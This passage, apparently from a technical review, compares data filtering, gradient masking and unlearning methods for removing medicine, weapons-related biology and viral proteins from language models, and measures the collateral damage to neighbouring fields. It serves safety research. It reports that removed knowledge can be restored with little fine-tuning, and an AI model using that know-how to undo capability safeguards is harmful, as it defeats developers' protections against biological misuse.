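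Rathi and Radford's conclusion that filtering becomes more effective with scale does not seem to hold in Glarou and Jaggi's table, where document filtering raised medical task loss by 1.39 nats in the smallest model and 1.27 in the largest. The rise in biology loss has no clear trend either, falling from 0.49 to 0.30 and then increasing to 0.44. For token filtering, the jump in biology damage at the largest size coincides with the switch from 15% to 20%, so it is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

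Small differences between model sizes don't mean much, because the biology rise also varies within a single model late in training. For Glarou and Jaggi's smallest document-filtered model, it averaged 0.49 nats near the end of training but was 0.43 at the very end. For the 224-million-parameter token-filtered model, the figures were 0.61 and 0.69. The change from 0.40 to 0.44 between the two largest document-filtered models is smaller than either of those differences.

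A filter can raise loss by the same amount at every model size and still cause a compute slowdown that grows with size. This removes much of the apparent conflict between the groups. Larger models have less error left to eliminate, so each further reduction of 0.1 nats takes more compute than the last. For example, suppose a baseline's loss has a floor, and the part above it shrinks as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.15. If that part is 1 nat at 113 million parameters, a filter that raises the loss by 0.1 nats causes a 1.9× slowdown. At 1,030 million parameters, that part is about 0.52 nats, and the same rise causes a 3.3× slowdown.

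By the same arithmetic, if the damage to biology stays at roughly the same number of nats, it will amount to more wasted compute as models grow. For a very large model, a filter that raises biology loss only slightly could waste a large share of the compute used to learn biology. Models would still improve at biology as they grow, but they would lag behind unfiltered models.

Larger models might instead recover more of the biology from the text that survives. Rathi and Radford expect this because larger models learn more from each example, and their experiments with aggressive filters suggest the same. But larger models will also learn more from the medical text that the filter misses. Rathi and Radford say filtering could stop improving with scale, and eventually get worse, once models can learn a dangerous subject from a few stray samples. They suggest extending the scaling experiments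 beyond 7 billion parameters, about four times the size of the largest model in either study. At the sizes tested so far, medicine has taken more compute to relearn as models grew, while the biology damage in Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models has not clearly shrunk or grown.

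## Experiments that drew the line somewhere else

Medicine and biology may be unusually easy or unusually hard to separate, so it helps to look at other divisions researchers have tried. Removing biology while keeping medicine did little harm to what models learned about medicine and neighbouring fields. Removing viral proteins from models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose did almost no harm to what they learned about other proteins. Researchers have also removed the biology closest to weapons, which matters most to developers, but their tests were not precise enough to show how much ordinary biology survived.

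### Removing biology and keeping medicine

Shilov and colleagues reversed the medical experiment by making biology the domain to forget and medicine one of the neighbouring domains to protect, along with chemistry and "Earth and environment". They trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia.

Wikipedia's own classification service scores each article against 64 topics. Shilov and colleagues assigned each article its highest-scoring topic, and biology articles held 3.7% of the tokens. They tested a weak document filter that removed only the biology articles and a strict one that also removed every article on the three neighbouring sciences, because those were the most likely to contain stray biology. The filtered models trained for as many steps as the baseline, with other articles replacing the removed ones. Each result is an average over three training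 runs.

The table shows each method's compute penalty, which is the compute slowdown expressed as a percentage. A negative penalty means the model did better than the baseline. Selective gradient masking, in the last row, is the group's own alternative to filtering.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
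| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The strict filter removed hardly any more biology than the weak one but did far more damage to the neighbouring sciences. The compute slowdown rose from 20× to 25× for biology and from about 1.1× to 3× for the neighbouring sciences.

Most of that damage is unsurprising, since the strictly filtered model never trained on an article about medicine or chemistry. The 7% shows that removing biology does very little damage to the neighbouring fields when their own articles are kept. The model, the corpus and the tests were the same in both cases, so the jump from 7% to 67% must come from discarding the neighbouring fields' articles.

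This helps explain the medical experiments. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter removed about an eighth of all non-medical text, and probably a larger share of biology. If medicine and biology behave like the subjects on Wikipedia, losing that non-medical text hurt their model's knowledge of biology more than losing medical knowledge did.

The penalties also allow a rough comparison with the selectivity ratio. Under the power law, a slowdown of S raises the logarithm of the loss by α ln S. If α is the same for both subjects, it cancels, and the rise for the neighbours divided by the rise for biology is about

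ln S(neighbours) / ln S(biology)

This gives ratios of 0.02 for the weak filter, 0.34 for the strict filter and 0.10 for masking. These figures are approximate because Shilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each group of subjects, but 0.02 is still far below the 1.29 that Glarou and Jaggi's smallest document-filtered model had on research papers.

The 0.02 figure probably understates the harm. The neighbouring sciences include geology and climate, which have much less to do with biology than medicine does, so the penalty on medicine alone may well be above 7%. The weakly filtered model was also trained on about 4% more text on every other subject, which offsets some of the harm. The classifier that chose the articles to remove also sorted the test articles, so if it labelled a page on antibodies as biology, the model's poor performance on that page counts as success. The filter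 also left plenty of biology in articles on other topics, and Shilov and colleagues expect that a perfect filter would do more harm to the neighbouring sciences.

A repeat of the experiment used "Military and warfare" as the forget domain and history, biography and transportation as its neighbours. The three methods compared much as before, so the pattern isn't limited to the sciences.

### Confining biology to a few weights

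Selective gradient masking lets the model train on biology but tries to keep what it learns in a small set of weights, which the developer then deletes. It works like this:

1. Before training, the researchers reserve a small part of every layer for biology. On Wikipedia they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately.
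2. When the model reads a biology article, it makes its predictions with all its weights. The training algorithm works out how each weight should change, but the researchers set the changes to zero for every weight outside the reserved part.
3. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switch the reserved weights off. The model has to learn to predict this text without them.
4. On the remaining articles, the model trains normally.
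5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero for good.

Masking can do better than a filter at the fourth step. Many of those remaining articles contain some biology that the labels miss, and a filter leaves it in the training data with no later way to remove its effect. With masking, the reserved weights already specialise in biology by then, so stray biology tends to change them more than it changes the rest. Deleting those weights then removes much of what the model learned from it.

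Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights set aside for Spanish, a 64-million-parameter model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the weights they kept. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

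Spanish and English are easy to separate, though, because a Spanish sentence contains few English words. The method was less precise with biology and medicine, which share much of their vocabulary and many of their facts. Masking set the model back 38% in the neighbouring sciences, so either the reserved weights must have held much that was useful for medicine, chemistry or the environment, or the masking must have kept the other weights from learning it.

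On general subjects, masking set the model back by the equivalent of 5% or 6% of its compute (the paper gives both figures). A developer would compare masking with filtering, which improved performance on those subjects. The masked model would need about 16% more compute to match the weakly filtered model there.

Shilov and colleagues compare models at equal loss on the subjects they want to keep, and conclude that masking offers a better trade-off than either filter. If the weakly filtered model is stopped early, when it is still as bad at the neighbouring sciences as the finished masked model, it knows more biology than the masked model. But no developer would choose to stop there. When both models are fully trained, the weak filter gives a 20× slowdown on biology with a 7% penalty on the neighbouring sciences, while masking gives a slowdown of about 100× with a 38% penalty. Masking could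 be worth it for knowledge of how to start a pandemic, but the weak filter looks better for a subject like medicine, where the aim is to do as little damage as possible.

Another advantage of masking is that the same training run also produces a model that retains its biology before the deletion, which the developer could offer to vetted users. In the version that Shilov and colleagues mainly tested, however, this model already had a biology penalty of 85%. A looser version reduced this to 30%, but its biology penalty after deletion was only 88%, somewhat less than simple filtering achieved.

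### Removing hazardous biology and keeping the rest

O'Brien and colleagues drew the line within biology, between knowledge that borders on weapons work and general biology. They represented the former with 24,453 papers that accompany the WMDP questions and the latter with about 66,000 papers.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages, and the first is a list of 6,178 keywords. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from the weapons-related papers and then discarded those it classified as irrelevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the weapons-related papers. A document with two or more of these terms goes to the second stage, a classifier that scores the whole text. They set the classifier's threshold at about 0.01 out of 1, so a document passes only if the classifier rates it as almost certainly harmless.

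The researchers trained two filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters. The strong filter removed every document the keywords flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a final part with more scientific text. The weak filter also used only keywords in the main part, but added the classifier in the final part, where it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. The researchers also replaced removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same.

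Without the classifier, the keyword list catches 98% of weapons-related documents with a precision of 44%, on a test set in which more than a third of the documents were weapons-related. Such documents are far rarer on the web, so the precision there could be quite different, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure it.

The test results show how often the list flags ordinary biology. On the version of the test without web pages, the list had 98% recall and 58% precision. That set had 9,782 weapons-related documents and 12,884 harmless ones, so the list must have flagged about 16,500 documents, of which about 6,900 were harmless. That is roughly half of the harmless documents, and most of those were general biology papers or rewritten versions of them.

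O'Brien and colleagues print 100 of the keywords, including "bioinformatics", "taq dna polymerase" and "t4 dna ligase". The last two are enzymes that biologists use to copy and join DNA in many kinds of harmless work. A protocol for cloning a tomato gene could easily mention both, and the strong filter would then drop it.

The classifier also made some strange decisions. It failed to clear documents such as a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, a paper on the causes of Crohn's disease and an article on lung transplant rejection. The filter was aimed at weapons, but it also removed a fair amount of medicine: O'Brien and colleagues found that the scientific papers it removed were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology.

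The table gives the main scores. Blind guessing gets 25% on each test.

| Model | WMDP biology, stricter multiple choice | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

When the models weren't shown the answer options, filtering lowered their scores to about chance. When the options were shown, the weakly filtered model still scored half as far above chance as the baseline did. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain. Knowledge of ordinary biology probably helps too, since a student who knows how viruses copy themselves can often rule out a wrong answer about a modified virus. If so, part of the filtered model's remaining margin above chance comes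 from knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

The MMLU scores look reassuring. In a post about the work, O'Brien and colleagues say they were surprised at how little harm came from removing around 10% of the data, and conclude that underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering. The small drop under the strong filter is hard to interpret, because differences of about a point may be chance variation in training. Another of their models used the classifier throughout, so it lost fewer documents than the weakly filtered model, yet it scored 43.9%.

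However, a steady MMLU score is almost no evidence that a model has kept its knowledge of biology. The two biology subjects supply about 3% of the questions, so a ten-point drop in biology would lower the total by only 0.3 points. O'Brien and colleagues charted the biology subjects separately and describe the effects on general abilities as minor. But the margin of error is about ±4.5 points, so there could be no damage or a loss that a biologist would notice.

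They also left virology and medical genetics out of both the biology score and the general score, because those subjects overlap with WMDP. Including them would have counted some of the filter's intended effect as harm. But as a result, nobody tested the legitimate knowledge closest to what the filter targets, where a filter this broad is most likely to do damage. They counted the other medical subjects in the general score, along with law and history, so there is no separate score for medicine.

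Chen and colleagues filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which lowered the model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8% and removed a third of the baseline's small lead over guessing. They reported that the model kept its useful abilities, which is probably true. But if filtering had harmed biology a third as much as it harmed weapons knowledge, as in the worst medical exam results, the biology score would have fallen by one point, too little for an ordinary exam to detect. The experiment shows that a developer can remove some hazardous text with little loss of useful abilities, but not what would happen to biology if the developer removed nearly all of it.

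### Removing viral proteins and keeping the others

The line is much sharper for proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the models' training data, which contained no prose.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings by filling in hidden letters. Biologists use the trained model to predict, for example, which mutations would stop a protein from working. Maiwald and colleagues used a well-known design, ESM-2, to build models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained them on up to 49.5 million proteins.

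They compared filters of different widths. The narrowest removed only proteins from virus families that infect humans, about 0.1% of the data. A wider one removed all viral proteins, 0.9% of the data. The widest removed 4.8%, because it also covered any protein from another organism that matched a viral protein at 30% or more of its positions, over at least 80% of the length.

The next table shows how much the two widest filters raised the loss on viral proteins, in nats.

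| Parameters | All viral proteins removed | Viral proteins and close relatives removed |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.161 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.259 |

The loss on non-viral proteins never changed by more than 0.008 nats. For the largest model trained without viral proteins, the selectivity ratio is therefore below 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 on Glarou and Jaggi's exams.

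Two practical tests gave similar results. Maiwald and colleagues compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. In the largest model, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the average rank correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for other proteins. They also tested whether the models could predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The largest model's precision fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 on non-viral ones.

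The effect on viral proteins grew with each increase in model size, as Rathi and Radford found for medicine. Maiwald and colleagues trained each protein model only once, but chance would be unlikely to produce a steady rise across five sizes. They cite a similar trend in work by Roland and colleagues (2026) on ordinary language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

The separation is clean, but the filter didn't remove much, which makes it easier to leave neighbouring subjects intact. A rise of 0.173 nats means that the largest model still assigned the right amino acid about 84% of the probability it would have had without filtering. For Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model, the equivalent figure for right answers to medical questions was only 28%.

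A single family, the retroviruses, which include HIV, also accounted for about 78% of the total rise in the largest model's viral loss. The unfiltered model was much better at retroviruses than at any other family, with a loss of 1.05 nats against 1.64 for the next best, so there was more for the filter to remove. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing viral proteins raised the loss on influenza A by only 0.008 nats. A developer worried about influenza would have gained almost nothing from the filter, because the model had learned little about influenza from viral proteins that it didn't also learn from other proteins.

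The test of non-viral proteins also has a gap. It used 3,000 proteins drawn at random, but the proteins most at risk are the close relatives of viral proteins. The widest filter removed about 1.9 million of these relatives, roughly 4% of all non-viral proteins. If the loss on them rose by 0.1 nats and nothing else changed, the average would rise by 0.004 nats, well within the range that Maiwald and colleagues observed. They could check this by scoring the relatives separately, much as Glarou and Jaggi scored abstracts on subjects close to medicine.

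### Why proteins are easier to sort than prose

Every protein in the training data comes with a record of the organism it belongs to, and an international taxonomy lists which organisms are viruses. Maiwald and colleagues could therefore look up whether a protein was viral without using a classifier. Biologists had already settled that question for nearly every entry, though a few entries had to be corrected by hand for narrower categories, such as viruses on government control lists.

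Each protein record also covers only one protein, so a tomato protein and a viral protein don't share a record. The protein filter therefore avoids the mixed documents that cause so much trouble when filtering prose.

Even with good labels, though, similar sequences turn up on both sides of the line, because viruses pick up genes from their hosts and hosts carry the remains of old viruses. The table's two columns show that, in the largest model, removing the viral proteins' non-viral relatives added 0.086 nats to the rise from removing the viral proteins themselves. About a third of the total effect therefore came from proteins correctly classified as non-viral. In the 35-million-parameter model, removing the relatives made almost no difference.

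Even with perfectly labelled data, a filter can leave a model able to learn the removed subject, and larger models seem better at doing so. The same is probably true of medicine. A large model might work out a good deal about how a drug acts from biochemistry that is clearly not medical.

At least among viruses, filtering doesn't seem to have much effect beyond the families removed. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data of the 650-million-parameter model, performance fell mostly on those families. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80.

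### How the borders compare

The next table ranks the four borders from cleanest labels to messiest. The judgements about overlap are rough because only the Wikipedia and protein studies offer a way to measure it.

| Removed | Kept | Source of the labels | Overlap between the two | Measured harm to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | Other proteins | Taxonomic records | Low, with some close relatives | Almost none |
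| Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | One topic per Wikipedia article | Moderate | Small with the weak filter, large with the strict one |
| Medicine | Biology | Classifiers for documents or tokens | High | Up to a third of the harm to medicine on exams, possibly more on research papers |
| Weapons-related biology | Ordinary biology | Keywords, sometimes with a classifier | Very high | Unclear, because the tests are too coarse |

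Medicine ranks in the lower half on both counts. It did worse than proteins and Wikipedia, which suggests that the harm to biology isn't an inevitable result of filtering. Weapons-related biology ranks last on both counts. Its good MMLU scores don't contradict that ranking, because they would be about the same even if a filter had badly damaged biology.

The ranking can't establish that cleaner labels lead to cleaner removal, because the borders with the cleanest labels also tend to have the least overlap. The studies differ in almost everything else too. The largest protein model has 3 billion parameters and the Wikipedia model has 254 million, one group measured loss on encyclopedia articles while another used exams, and the filters removed between 0.1% and 20% of the data.

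Comparisons within a single study are more trustworthy. Shilov and colleagues varied only the width of the filter and found that most of the harm to neighbouring subjects came from discarding those subjects' own text. Maiwald and colleagues kept the labels accurate, varied how many related subjects they removed, and found that overlap still mattered. Both problems are therefore real, but nobody has measured how much each contributes to the damage to biology when researchers remove medicine.

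Proteins would be a good place to start separating the effects of random labeling errors from those of errors near the border. Researchers could deliberately mislabel proteins that have clean taxonomic labels, for instance by marking a random tenth of non-viral proteins as viral in one experiment and the same number of close relatives of viral proteins in another. If the random errors did little harm and the errors near the border did a lot, a better classifier for prose would need to focus on pages about immunology and cell biology, and its overall accuracy would matter much less.

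## Why neighbouring fields do or do not come apart inside a model

Clean labels wouldn't be enough if a model couldn't lose medicine without also losing biology. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, expect this to depend on entanglement, the degree to which a model uses the same internal features for both fields. Applied to medicine and biology, their argument has three steps:

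1. Medicine and biology share many facts and concepts.
2. A model stores what they share only once, so both fields rely on the same weights.
3. Removing medicine changes those weights and therefore damages biology.

Medicine and biology certainly share facts, though medicine depends on biology more than biology depends on medicine. To explain how penicillin kills bacteria, a doctor has to know how bacteria build their cell walls, but a microbiologist can explain cell walls without mentioning penicillin. Shared facts can also protect a field when its neighbour is filtered out. Medical articles explain much of the biology they need, which may be why Shilov and colleagues could filter biology out of Wikipedia with little harm to the neighbouring sciences. The claims about storage and damage are less certain than the claim that the fields share facts.

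### Whether a model stores shared knowledge once

Storing shared knowledge once saves space, so training might favour it. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) makes this case for programming, where Python and C express the same computations in different symbols. The researchers built a toy dataset in which three "functions" each appear in eight "languages", and argue that such data favours learning each function once. But one of their models, which used dense attention, predicted the sequences about as well but showed much weaker reuse at the positions they tested.

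*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) found that models often store the same thing several times. Howe and Wingate gave a model up to eight copies of its vocabulary, so that the same kind of English text could appear in eight codes with no tokens in common. A 42-million-parameter model with eight codes needed five times as many training steps to reach a given loss as a model with one code, although it could have learned English once by treating the codes as equivalent. When every copy of a word started with the same internal values, the model no longer needed the extra steps, so a shared solution existed that ordinary training didn't reach.

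That case was deliberately hard, because nothing in the codes showed that they were related. Medicine and biology use many of the same words, which should make sharing much easier. Howe and Wingate trained small models on several real languages and found partial sharing.

Separate copies wouldn't necessarily protect biology either. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that ordinary training tends to produce redundant copies of a concept and entangle them with unrelated functions. If so, a model could store a fact about cells twice, and removing medicine could still damage both copies.

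*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurements of how much fields overlap inside a model. The study covered six mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many groups of neurons. For each kind of text, including medicine, mathematics, code and chat, the researchers identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Two samples from the same field shared 58% to 74% of these neurons. Samples from different fields shared 15% to 24%, which is still more than the roughly 6% expected by chance. Most of the important neurons therefore differ between unrelated fields.

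Biology wasn't one of the fields compared, and its neuron overlap with medicine is probably higher than 24%. Overlap depends on format as well as knowledge, since multiple-choice questions and free text on the same subject shared only about 35% of their top neurons.

Overlap probably also depends on the layer. Rathi and Radford suspected that the difference between medicine and biology is clearer in later layers, and Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, makes a similar argument about dangerous and harmless science. In the last quarter of the layers of four open-weight models, about 8% of the dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the activation vectors for harmless questions, but capturing 99% took between 27% and 73%. There appears to be plenty of room to remove dangerous knowledge without touching the harmless kind if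 preserving 95% of that variation is enough, but less if 99% must be preserved.

Ronchetti then changed the models only in directions they barely used for the harmless questions. One model's rate of answering harmful requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, but another's fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Both kept perfect scores on the matched harmless questions. The smaller drop in the second model may mean that much of its dangerous knowledge lay in directions it also used for harmless science, though the method may have worked less well on that model for other reasons.

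### Whether removing one field damages the other

A little calculus shows how overlap could turn into damage. Let g_m be the gradient of the loss on medical text, the direction in weight space that raises that loss fastest, and g_b the same for biology. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, takes a small step of size η along g_m. To a first approximation, the two losses then rise by

medicine: η |g_m|²

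biology: η (g_b · g_m)

The selectivity ratio of the step is therefore

(g_b · g_m) / |g_m|² = (|g_b| / |g_m|) cos φ

where φ is the angle between the gradients. If they are at right angles, biology is unharmed. If they have equal lengths and are 73° apart, the ratio is about 0.3. The angle describes one model at one moment, so it can change during training, and different unlearning methods take different steps.

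Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that the choice of unlearning method can reverse the effect of entanglement. They had four models unlearn facts about Harry Potter and, separately, about US senators. They scored each question by how closely the people and things it mentions are connected in the source texts. Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, which retrains the model to give generic answers, left a weaker positive correlation. After gradient ascent, the correlation was negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, so better-connected facts were more likely to disappear. Shah and colleagues suggest that these facts share weights with many others, so repeated steps keep changing the same weights. They tested only facts inside the forget domain, not facts from a neighbouring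 field.

In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), researchers used RMU to remove biosecurity knowledge from a model. Its WMDP score fell from 67.5% to 30.9%, but its score on biology questions in MMLU also fell, from 72.9% to 66.0%, and its medical score fell from 57.8% to 53.6%. When they left out one step in writing the text used for unlearning, the WMDP score fell further, to 27.3%, while biology stayed at 71.8% and medicine at 58.2%. The losses were in other subjects, as the score across all of MMLU dropped from 59.6% to 54.5%. Both runs started from the same model, so the entanglement of fields inside it can't alone explain how much biology it lost.

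### Models built to be more or less entangled

To isolate the effect of entanglement, researchers need models that differ in entanglement but are trained on the same data. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six such models on English Wikipedia, each with 254 million parameters. To vary entanglement, they used selective gradient masking, which steers biology into a few reserved weights, but they didn't delete those weights afterwards. They trained one model without masking and applied masking to the other five for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

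They checked that this had worked by running test passages through each model and averaging the final-layer activation vectors of each passage. Each passage then becomes a point, and the biology passages form one cloud while passages on other subjects form another. On three standard measures of the distance between clouds, biology moved further from everything else as masking increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking. General subjects and the sciences closest to biology also moved apart from each other, but only a quarter to a third as much.

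Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model: RMU, weighted gradient ascent and weight divergence regularisation. They compared the side effects at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4 nats. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, concentrating on tokens the model predicts confidently, while training normally on general text. Weight divergence regularisation trains on general text while pushing the weights away from their original values. The table compares the damage in the most disentangled models with the damage in the model without masking.

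| Unlearning method | Damage to general subjects | Damage to medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | Slightly lower, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

This is good evidence that the way a model organises its knowledge affects how cleanly unlearning works. The data and unlearning methods were the same for all six models, and the three with the most masking did better as a group than the three with the least. The fourfold improvement under RMU matters less than it sounds, because RMU did little damage to general subjects in the first place.

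Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that entanglement may not be the whole explanation. Masking also gathers biology into a small set of weights, which might make it easier to unlearn even if its features resemble those of other subjects. The models also started with different losses. Shilov and colleagues' fully masked model was already much worse at biology before they deleted any weights, so a rise of 0.4 nats may not mean the same thing in every model.

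### Why filtering need not behave like unlearning

Unlearning has to change features that medicine and biology already share. With filtering, the medical features never form, or form only weakly, so there is little or nothing to remove. The shared features can still develop from biology text.

To first order, filtering and unlearning both harm biology more when its overlap with medicine is greater. An ordinary training step on medical text would have lowered the biology loss by about η (g_b · g_m), and filtering gives up that gain. But training continues after each omitted step, and if the model is still poor at predicting text about cell receptors, every later page on the subject trains it to improve. Unlearning normally happens at the end, leaving only a short period of training on retained text to repair the damage.

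Filtering should therefore do little harm to concepts that biology text covers well, but more harm to biological knowledge that appears mainly in medical writing, such as the normal function of a gene that people study because its mutations cause disease.

Overlap may be a bigger problem for removing medicine, since the model can learn some of it from the remaining biology, much as Maiwald and colleagues' models learned about viral proteins from related ones. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes a harder case, in which an unwanted ability comes from a combination of ordinary skills and can't be traced to particular training examples.

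Removing medicine could help biology in a very small model by freeing up capacity. When Howe and Wingate trained a model on English and Russian with separate vocabularies, it did worse at English than a model trained only on English. Replacing the Russian with random noise did not cause this harm, which suggests that the two languages were competing for capacity. Capacity is probably less of a constraint in the medical experiments, which used about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with thousands in Howe and Wingate's.

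### RMU and suppression during pretraining

RMU makes a model's activations on the forget domain useless to its later layers. The researchers choose a layer near the middle and a random direction u, and then adjust the weights to reduce

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer, x_f is text from the forget domain, x_r is text to retain, and h₀ is the vector that the original model produced. The first term pushes activations on medical text towards a meaningless vector of size c. The second keeps activations on other text close to their original values, and α sets the strength of this second term. Training changes only the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it.

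How well RMU protects biology therefore depends on the retained text. Rathi and Radford used books from Project Gutenberg, which are mostly old and contain little modern biology. Glarou and Jaggi used pages that had passed their medical filter, which had already removed many pages on subjects close to medicine. Neither choice gave special protection to the biology most at risk.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method, DETER, pretrains the model on the document-filtered corpus and also trains it against medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on medical pages, which lowers the probability it gives to that text. These pages are the most medical-looking 5% of the corpus, and all of them come from the 20% that the filter removed. Ordinary training then resumes and can repair damage to other subjects. The extra steps add about 2% to the training compute.

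The suppression method is meant to make medicine harder to restore. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with 1,030-million-parameter models, the suppressed model needed training on 2.09 million PubMed tokens to bring its PubMed loss down to the baseline's, compared with 0.10 million for the filtered model and 0.15 million for the RMU model. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

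Both methods build on the document-filtered model, which had already lost some biology, so the "added" columns below subtract that earlier damage. All figures are increases in task loss, in nats.

| Parameters | Method | Medicine | Biology | Ratio | Added medicine | Added biology | Added ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | RMU | +3.54 | +0.96 | 0.27 | 2.15 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 113 million | Suppression | +3.94 | +1.01 | 0.26 | 2.55 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
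| 224 million | RMU | +3.61 | +0.78 | 0.22 | 2.37 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 224 million | Suppression | +4.19 | +0.73 | 0.17 | 2.95 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 521 million | RMU | +5.10 | +1.01 | 0.20 | 3.73 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 521 million | Suppression | +4.79 | +0.70 | 0.15 | 3.42 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 1,030 million | RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.24 | 3.42 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 1,030 million | Suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 0.14 | 2.82 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

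Suppression and RMU were about equally selective in the smallest model. In the largest, suppression added 2.82 nats to the medical loss and 0.15 to the biology loss. Biology task loss can drift by about 0.1 nats late in training, so the true ratio of the biology increase to the medical increase might be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.09. Suppression also used a gentler setting on the largest model, with ascent steps at three times the normal learning rate instead of five. But the ratio also fell steadily across the three smaller models, which all used the same setting.

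RMU might have spared more biology if Glarou and Jaggi had tuned it to do so. Among the versions with acceptable general performance, they chose the one that best resisted retraining. In the largest model, that version had a retain weight α of 1, compared with 125 in the smallest.

A model with a billion parameters can evidently treat medicine and biology differently. The low ratio for suppression is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the entanglement argument. If the two fields relied on the same features throughout, raising the medical loss by almost three more nats should have hurt performance on biology much more.

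Even if suppression impairs a model on medicine but not biology, it doesn't follow that the model stores the two separately. Before any retraining, suppression raised the largest model's loss on PubMed by 8.04 nats, whereas filtering alone raised it by 0.21. A model that simply hadn't learned medicine wouldn't have such a high loss, so the suppressed model must have learned to avoid medical text. To do that, it needs to recognise medical passages, which is easier than keeping all its medical and biological knowledge apart.

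### What the variations suggest about shared features

Glarou and Jaggi also changed details of their method while keeping the fields and the data the same. In one comparison, they changed only whether ordinary training and suppression shared the optimiser's statistics. An optimiser keeps running statistics of past gradients and uses them with the current gradient to compute each step. In the main experiments, ordinary training and suppression kept separate statistics. When the two shared one set, gradients from each influenced the other's steps.

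In a 113-million-parameter model, loss rose by 0.57 nats on biology abstracts and 0.47 on PubMed with separate statistics, and by 25.60 and 10.99 with shared statistics. Guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.5 nats, so with shared statistics the model did far worse on biology than uniform guessing would, although its loss on ordinary web pages hardly changed. Nearly all the added medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining.

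The fields overlapped just as much in both versions, but the damage to biology differed by a factor of 45, so the training procedure greatly affected the amount of damage. The overlap may still determine which subjects are vulnerable, since biology was damaged and ordinary web pages weren't. It is also possible that the suppression steps damaged the model's handling of the dense technical style that abstracts and medical papers share, rather than its knowledge of biology.

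Starting suppression later did more harm to biology at every model size Glarou and Jaggi tested. In the 521-million-parameter model, biology task loss rose by 1.02 nats when suppression started 60% of the way through training, compared with 0.70 when it ran from the beginning. This is hard to explain by feature separation alone. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training a model hasn't yet separated the features it uses for medicine from those it uses for other subjects, so early suppression could damage the other subjects too. But an early start also gives the model more time to repair biology, which may matter more than how well separated the features are. The later runs also fitted the same number of suppression steps into less training, which left shorter gaps for repair.

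Suppressing only the medical tokens in each page, rather than the whole page, made little difference. On research text, the rise on biology divided by the rise on PubMed was 1.11 when the 113-million-parameter model trained against whole pages. Glarou and Jaggi tried two ways of selecting medical tokens, which gave ratios of 1.04 and 1.12. Non-medical words in the suppressed pages therefore can't account for most of the damage to biology abstracts. The pages were already highly medical, so token selection might help more with mixed documents.

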